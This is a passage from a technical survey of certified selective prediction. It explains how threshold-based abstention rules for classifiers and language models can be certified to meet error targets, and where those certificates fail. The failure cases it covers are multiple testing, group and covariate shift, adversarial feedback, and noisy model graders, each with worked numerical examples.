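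The staged cascade, as printed, has the same gap as the binary search. The first model's errors determine the first threshold, and that threshold determines which calibration questions reach the second stage, but the second test treats this selection as fixed. Fresh data for the second stage would close the gap.

### Two limits without dividing $\delta$

Jia and colleagues also let the user cap how often the system resorts to retrieval. Each pair of thresholds then has two p-values, one for the error rate and one for the retrieval rate, and the method uses the larger. It doesn't have to divide $\delta$ between the two limits, because a pair that breaks either limit can be certified only if the test of that limit wrongly passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

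The developer in the running example could use the same rule to certify a 5% error target and a coverage floor of 37%, provided both were fixed in advance. The p-value for the error target is again 3.6%. If coverage were 37%, the probability of 400 or more acceptances in 1,000 inputs would be 2.7%. Both values are below 5%, so both limits pass. The earlier calculation had to split $\delta$ because it reported a confidence bound for each quantity, and either bound could be false.

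*BalanceRAG* defines the retrieval rate as the share of questions sent to retrieval, but the rates it reports seem to count only the retrieval answers that the system accepted. With Qwen2.5-3B and a cap of 50%, it reports a rate of 47.1%. The model answered 38.6% of the questions from memory, so the other 61.4% must have reached the retrieval stage.

### Choosing low-risk cancer patients

The trade-off between these searches also arises in medicine. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* describes a trial of less intensive treatment that should enrol only patients with a low chance of an adverse event, for example at most 10% within three months. A threshold on a survival model's score determines who is eligible. Because some patients leave follow-up early, the exact binomial test can't be used.

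The study compares three searches. A greedy search takes the most permissive threshold whose individual bound passes, but it didn't reliably meet the target in the experiments. With $L$ thresholds, its failure probability could be as high as $L\delta$. Simultaneous bounds fix this, but the study describes the Bonferroni version as overly conservative.

The study's preferred method for simultaneous bounds is therefore a bootstrap. It simulates how the estimated risks at all thresholds would fluctuate together, so it can use the overlap between the predictions accepted at neighbouring thresholds. The guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

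The third search is fixed-sequence testing along two paths, each with $\delta/2$. One path starts at a predicted survival probability of 90%, where a well-calibrated model would have an event rate near the target, and the other starts at 95%, in case the first start is already too permissive. This usually selected more patients than the simultaneous bounds, but sometimes selected fewer because noisy estimates can stop a path early. Its bounds are also approximate, except that the study recommends a finite-sample bound when a threshold selects about 15 patients or fewer.

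### Refuting a claim about a whole menu of rules

The auditor from the earlier example, who checks a vendor's claim of at least 90% coverage with at most 10% errors, faces the opposite task. The vendor claims only that some rule on a fixed menu achieves this, without saying which. The menu might be all thresholds, or all unions of a few ranges of the confidence score. To refute the claim, the auditor has to rule out every rule on the menu, because the vendor can respond to one rule's failure by pointing to another.

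Cieślak and Czyżewski analyse the intersection-union test, the natural way to do this. For each rule, the auditor computes an upper bound on coverage and a lower bound on selective risk. The auditor excludes the rule if the coverage bound is below the coverage floor or the risk bound is above the target, and rejects the vendor's claim only if every rule is excluded.

The auditor needs no correction for the size of the menu. If the claim is true, at least one rule meets both limits, and that rule doesn't depend on the audit sample. Rejecting the claim means excluding every rule, including this one, which can happen only if one of its two bounds is false. Each bound is false with probability at most $\delta/2$, so the probability of rejecting a true claim is at most $\delta$. A longer menu can only make a false rejection less likely, whereas it gives a developer more chances to certify a bad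 threshold by accident.

Letting the vendor drop more inputs also makes a false claim harder to reject, so the auditor needs more labelled inputs. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 14% of inputs at every level of confidence, so the claim is false for every rule. The auditor has 640 labelled inputs, ten in each of 64 equal ranges of the score, and the menu allows any combination of ranges. If the vendor must keep 90% of inputs, it can drop the six ranges with the most errors, and the observed error rate among the rest will typically be about 11.8%. If it must keep only half, it can drop the worst 32 ranges, and the observed rate falls to about 5.6%, though the true rate is still 14%. The auditor can't reject the claim while some rule appears to satisfy it on the audit data.

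For menus of up to $K$ score ranges, Cieślak and Czyżewski prove how the required sample grows. Let $\kappa$ be the coverage floor, and let $\gamma$ be the amount by which even the best rule misses the error target. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the auditor needs

$$N\asymp\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{K}{\gamma^2}$$

samples, when $K$ is large and $\gamma$ small. The intersection-union test achieves this rate, and no valid audit can do better against all such false claims, even one that knows the distribution of scores.

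With $K=4$ and $\gamma=0.04$, the formula gives 2,500 at a floor of 50%, where the first factor is 1, and 278 at a floor of 90%, where it is 1/9. The law leaves out constants, so these aren't actual sample sizes, but their ratio indicates that a rich menu should need about a ninth as many samples at the higher floor. At that floor, the vendor can reject at most a tenth of the inputs to avoid errors.

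The simulations show a smaller difference. Cieślak and Czyżewski set the target at 10% and the true risk at 14%, and measured how many more samples a menu of four ranges needed than a menu of one to reach an 80% chance of rejection. A 50% floor required 4.4 times as many extra samples as a 90% floor. The logarithmic factors account for most of the gap between this ratio and the predicted 9. With the correction Cieślak and Czyżewski use in their plots, the predicted ratio drops to 4.6.

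An auditor who knew more about the errors could sometimes use fewer samples. If the error rate were the same at every level of confidence, the number of samples needed by a different test would, in some cases, grow with the square root of the menu's complexity. That assumption is implausible for a useful confidence score, and Cieślak and Czyżewski found strong evidence against it in all four sets of classifier outputs they examined. On the same outputs, at a 90% floor, the intersection-union test rejected borderline claims at most 1.8% of the time, and a Bonferroni version needed several times more data to reject false ones.

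If the auditor fails to refute the claim, the vendor still has no certificate for any particular rule, because the sample may have been too small to refute a false claim. To deploy one of the rules with a guarantee, the vendor must choose and certify it, and so faces the developer's problem of searching and testing on the same labels.

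## Groups, error types and new inputs that a pooled certificate can miss

Because selective risk is an average, a threshold chosen by a properly corrected search can still give many of the people who rely on it a higher error rate than the certified one. All four views certify the error rate over accepted inputs with the same mix as the calibration sample, but they don't limit the error rate within a particular group or on a kind of input that the sample lacked.

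Suppose the 1,000 calibration inputs in the running example come from two groups, and the system accepts 40% of each.

| Group | Inputs | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 380 | 7 | 1.8% |
| B | 50 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Both | 1,000 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |

The exact bound is still 4.8%, so the developer can certify a 5% target. But if the observed rates are close to the true ones, about one in four answers given to users from group B is wrong.

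The certificate also depends on the mix of groups among the accepted answers. If group B's share of them rises to $s$ and nothing else changes, selective risk becomes $1.8\% + 23.2\%\times s$. The risk exceeds 5% once $s$ is above about 14%, and it is about 6.5% when $s$ is 20%. Coverage stays at 40%, so a developer who monitors only coverage would miss the increase.

### An audit of sound and image detectors

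Zhou and Wang's *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, from June 2026, measures how often certificates fail when the groups change. It compares four rules for choosing a threshold. The naive rule requires only the observed error rate to meet the target. The other three require a Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson or betting bound to meet the target, and divide $\delta=0.1$ among all the candidate thresholds. A trial counts as an overrun if the error rate among accepted test inputs exceeds the target.

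In simulations with 200 calibration examples and a 5% target error rate, the naive rule exceeded the target in 49% of trials when the model misclassified 10% of all inputs, and in 73% when it misclassified 30%. In an easier setting, with a 20% target and 10% of inputs misclassified, the naive rule never exceeded the target. The certified rules never exceeded the target in 2,700 runs.

The real data came from two sources. The first was recordings of seven types of machine, where an error is a missed fault. The second was a mix of real photographs and images from seven AI generators, where an error is a fake accepted as real. Under random splits, the naive rule exceeded the target error rate in 20% to 68% of trials on the recordings and 34% to 52% on the images. The certified rules exceeded it in at most 2% of trials.

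Zhou and Wang then simulated six groups whose error rates ranged from 5% to 45% and whose scores behaved differently. In the random splits, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. In the grouped splits, three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three supplied the test data.

| Rule and target | Overruns, random splits | Overruns, new groups | Overruns, new groups with the strictest group threshold |
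|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Naive, 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across the three targets, the Clopper-Pearson and betting rules exceeded the target error rate in 9% to 30% of trials with new groups, compared with the 10% allowed by $\delta$. The same bounds held on the same data under random splits, so the new groups caused the failures.

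On the images, new generators raised the overrun rate of the Clopper-Pearson rule only to 6% at a 20% target, but this average covers very different splits. The rule never overran when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It overran in 21% of splits with two of them and in every split with all three. Only one in 35 random choices of three test generators from the seven consists of the three hardest. The rule would fail almost every time for a developer whose users happen to favour those three, and an average over random choices would barely reflect this. For the machine sounds, valves were responsible for nearly all the failures. At a 40% target, the rule overran in 63% of splits that tested on valves and in none of the others.

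The last column of the table shows the results of computing a threshold for each calibration group and deploying the strictest. This precaution brought the certified rules back within the allowed 10%, but the average coverage of Clopper-Pearson fell from 62% to 2% at a 10% target, and from 70% to 3% on the images at a 40% target. Much of the drop is due to the small size of the groups. With 200 examples per group and $\delta$ divided among three groups and 200 thresholds, each group needs 83 accepted answers without an error to certify a 10% target, and a hard group rarely has that many. The precaution also carries no guarantee for a new group that is harder than any of the three, because the developer has only three groups from which to predict a fourth, however many examples each contains.

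### A separate threshold for each group

If the groups are known in advance, the developer can certify each one separately. This also protects against changes in the mix of groups, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the group rates and stays below 5% if every group's rate does. The system must be able to identify each input's group, and the distribution of inputs within each group must stay the same.

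In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a single threshold on ARC-Challenge with a 10% error target and $\delta=0.05$. They calibrated it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. The overall error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced both figures to zero.

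Salem and colleagues first defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score, so a harder test set had higher scores by construction. When they used another model's score instead, the error rate with a single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials. The single threshold was not quite sound even without a shift, since the error rate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sample, but a valid bound already allows for that. More likely causes are noise in the test error rates and the selection rule, which picks the loosest of 100 thresholds without a correction.

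Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all inputs at the root and smaller groups below. Each group gets an equal share of $\delta$ and its own threshold. An input goes first to its smallest group, and if that group's threshold rejects it, the next larger group can still accept it. The method calibrates each larger group only on inputs that the smaller groups did not accept, because those inputs tend to be harder.

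The method had no overruns in 500 trials with either model, but its coverage was 48% for both, down from 85% for Qwen and 70% for Llama with a single threshold. To find out whether the tree or the lower coverage was responsible, Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to accept the same share of questions. The worst difficulty level then exceeded a 10% error rate about as often with either method, in 1% to 2% of trials for these two models, compared with 70% to 96% with the original single threshold. So nearly all of the protection came from answering fewer questions, though the tree does find a safe coverage without needing it to be specified in advance.

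The method's theorem is weaker than it appears. The method searches 100 thresholds at each node without a correction, so the proof has the gap described in the previous section. When a larger group accepts inputs that smaller groups rejected, its certificate again covers only a pooled average. The answers to those inputs could be mostly right for easy questions and often wrong for hard ones, so the error rate on hard questions could exceed the target even if every node's certificate held.

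Changing the prompt can also create a new population of inputs, even when the users stay the same. When Salem and colleagues kept the threshold calibrated on the default prompt but asked Qwen to reason step by step, the error rate among accepted answers rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage dropped from 67% to 36%.

### Two kinds of error

Sometimes the groups that matter are the true classes. Suppose a screening system gives a definite answer to 960 healthy people and 40 ill ones. It wrongly flags 20 of the healthy people and wrongly clears 10 of the ill. Selective risk is 3%, yet a quarter of the ill people who got an answer were told they were healthy. The developer can't set separate thresholds for ill and healthy people, because no one knows who is ill when the threshold is applied.

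Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, put a separate limit on each class's error rate among its members who receive an answer:

$$R_i=\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong answer}\mid \text{class } i)}{\Pr(\text{any answer}\mid \text{class } i)}.$$

The classifier assigns one class when the score is above an upper cut-off and the other when it is below a lower cut-off, and abstains in between. For a fixed pair of cut-offs, the number of errors among a class's answered members is binomial, by the same conditioning argument as in the first view.

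Rava and Gang search all pairs without dividing $\delta$ among them by comparing every pair with the same reference sequence of simulated errors, which occur at exactly the target rate. They prove that a pair with too high an error rate can pass the test only if this sequence crosses the critical value at some point, and they compute the probability of that crossing exactly. The calibration examples from the two classes are independent, so each class can have a failure probability of 2.53% and both limits still hold with probability at least $0.9747^2$, or 95%. The procedure then combines all the passing pairs into one rule that answers at least as many inputs as any of them.

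The benefit depends on how well the developer could have ordered the tests in advance. In a simulation where the score ranked inputs almost perfectly, the method abstained on 42.2% of inputs and a fixed-sequence version of Learn then Test on 42.6%. With a harder problem and 200 calibration examples, the method abstained on 20.1% and the fixed-sequence version on 77.6%. In both settings, the method exceeded one of its limits in fewer than 1% of repetitions. Rava and Gang also tried it on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending among 6,172 people in Florida. With a 25% limit on each kind of error, it left 64% of people undecided, compared with 79% and 74% for two versions of Learn then Test. With 20% limits, it left 96% undecided.

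These limits still hold if the illness becomes more common, as long as ill people and healthy people each look as they did before. They could fail if a new variant caused milder symptoms, because that would change the scores of ill people.

### Reweighting old labels

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can adjust the old labels to match. This assumes covariate shift, meaning that some inputs become more or less common but the chance of error on any given input stays the same. Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration population. The new selective risk is then a ratio of two weighted averages over the old population, and it has a linear form as before:

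$$R_{\text{new}}=\frac{E[wAL]}{E[wA]},\qquad R_{\text{new}}\le\alpha\iff E[wA(L-\alpha)]\le 0 .$$

If group B grows from 5% to 20% of inputs, its members get a weight of 4 and members of group A get a weight of 0.84. The weighted count is then 25.9 errors in 400 acceptances, or 6.5%, but five errors from group B account for 77% of that count.

Once errors are weighted, their total no longer follows a binomial distribution. But if each example's weight $w$ is known and at most 4, the developer can keep each labelled example with probability $w/4$ and discard the rest. The retained examples are a random sample from the new population, so the exact binomial bound applies to them. About 100 of the 400 accepted answers would remain, and if six of those were wrong, the bound would be 11.5%. Capping large weights would keep more of the data, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*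 warns that this generally biases the estimate. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* extends its average guarantee to covariate shift by weighting its e-values in the same way.

Usually the weights are unknown. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study this case for a developer who must certify both an error target and a coverage floor $\beta$. The error target requires $n$ labelled examples from the old population. The floor requires only $m$ unlabelled inputs from the new one, because the developer can see which inputs the system accepts. Let the slack be the amount by which the floor falls below the highest coverage at which the error target can be met. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, certification with known weights becomes possible when the slack is at least

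$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{m}},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how far the error rates of the last inputs admitted exceed the target.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no method can reliably certify every such case, even with unlimited data. The developer therefore has to assume some structure. Liu and colleagues divide the inputs into cells fixed in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each cell, so the developer can estimate it from counts. The developer must then leave an extra margin for error in those estimates.

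That margin greatly reduces how often the method can issue a certificate. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 with known weights and 8 with estimated ones. Neither version broke its guarantee. A rule that plugged in estimates without a joint guarantee broke the limits significantly often in 662 settings. On a real shift between two question-answering collections, from Wikipedia articles to news, the method issued no certificate. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) addresses the same kind of shift by trying to rank inputs better, which could raise coverage but does not provide a certificate.

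A small number of new labels can produce a threshold that accepts more inputs than one based on many reweighted old labels. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, to ARC-Challenge. A threshold from reweighted MMLU-Pro labels accepted 38% of the questions, while one from 100 ARC-Challenge labels accepted 56%. With 25 new labels, no threshold could be certified. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* also uses new labels, drawn at random from the current window of inputs. Coverage within that window can be computed exactly from the system's log, so only the errors have to be estimated.

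### Updating the threshold as feedback arrives

Exchangeability fails most severely when an adversary chooses the inputs. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, consider a system that answers questions one at a time and receives only a thumbs up or down on the answers it gives. The person asking may know all the earlier questions and thresholds, but not the threshold about to be used. The system has no calibration sample. Instead, it draws a threshold at random from a grid in each round and shifts probability towards thresholds that have done well.

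Lee and colleagues score each threshold on how often it abstains and how far its errors exceed the target, weighting the errors much more heavily. Standard methods for such games bound the regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. From this they derive a bound on $\sum_t A_t(L_t-\alpha)$, the same linear quantity as in the third view, summed over the actual sequence of questions.

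One rating gives information about many thresholds. If the system answers a question with confidence 0.8, it would have given the same answer and received the same rating at any threshold up to 0.8. If it abstains, it would also have abstained at every other threshold above its confidence score. With 1,000 thresholds, using this information shrinks the leading regret bound by a factor of about 32.

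The resulting guarantee is still loose at ordinary scales. After 30,000 rounds with 1,000 thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem allows the error rate to exceed its target by up to 7.5 percentage points if the system answers everything, and by up to 14.4 points if it answers half. Reducing the 14.4 points to one would take about six million rounds.

In practice the method did better than that, but it didn't always meet its target. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions and ran the method for 60,000 rounds with a 10% target. With GPT-5.4 and a steady mix, the error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four-fifths did. Across these tests, the rate was about 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on the others, so the harder questions were again well above the target even when the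 overall rate was below it.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Every guarantee so far assumes that the labels are correct. For open-ended answers, the label often comes from another language model. Suppose such a grader passes a fraction $a$ of the wrong answers and faults a fraction $b$ of the right ones. The graded error rate $R'$ and the true one are then related by

$$R'=(1-a)R+b(1-R),\qquad R=\frac{R'-b}{1-a-b}.$$

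In the running example, the 4.8% bound applies to $R'$. If the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and never marks a right answer as wrong, the bound on the true error rate is $4.8/0.7$, or 6.9%, so the 5% target is no longer certified. If the grader also marks 2% of right answers as wrong, the bound is 4.1%. Whether a certified bound is too low therefore depends on which mistakes the grader makes.

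Salem and colleagues flipped calibration labels at random and concluded that noise makes a system cautious rather than unsafe. With 10% of labels flipped, coverage fell from 85% to 8.5% and overruns disappeared. The formula predicts this for random flips because most accepted answers are right, so flips mainly create false errors. At a 10% flip rate, a true error rate of 5% would look like 14%. A real grader may instead tend to mark wrong answers as right, which would make the error rate look too low. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language-model judges overstate how often web agents succeed.

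A grader's overall agreement with people doesn't determine the true error rate among accepted answers. The automatic grader that Lee and colleagues used agreed with people on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. If the same rate held among accepted answers and every disagreement was a wrong answer that the grader marked correct, a graded error rate of 5% would mean a true error rate of 13.3%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the grader's two error rates on a small human-labelled set and corrects the certification test for them, including the uncertainty in those estimates. It also derives the conditions, which aren't always met, under which the corrected test has more power than using the human labels alone. Suppose people check 100 random answers that the grader passed in the running example and find them all correct. The upper bound on the error rate among passed answers is then 3.0%, and adding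 this to the 4.8% gives a bound of 7.8%, with a total failure probability of 10%. If they had instead labelled 100 random accepted answers and found three errors, the exact bound would have been 7.6% without a grader, with a failure probability of 5%.

Another approach lets the grader abstain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language-model judge searches the web when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person if its confidence stays low. The certificate, calibrated on human labels, limits the judge's own error rate among the answers it grades.

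Gan and colleagues do this for records of AI agents at work, where exchangeability fails in another way because many agents attempt the same tasks, and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. On one set of 512 attempts at 32 web tasks, a standard certificate that treated the attempts as independent let the judge decide 98% of cases at a target error rate of 20%. When Gan and colleagues resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the target in 17.5% of resamples, while the certificate allowed 5%. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because resampling reuses the same 32 tasks. In simulations with a known true error rate, they couldn't make the standard certificate fail.

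Using one attempt per task restores independence but leaves only 32 examples. With $\delta=0.05$ divided among the study's 40 thresholds, 32 answers with no errors give an exact upper bound of 18.9% on the error rate. As this bound would suggest, the approach certified nothing on any of the study's seven data sets. Gan and colleagues propose TaskBoot, which certifies a threshold if almost all resamples of the tasks meet the target. It certified between 30% and 84% of cases wherever the judge was good enough. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of tasks grows. With few errors, it has the same weakness as the standard-error interval that Langford warned about. If the sample contains no errors, neither does any resample, so the bound is zero however few tasks there are.
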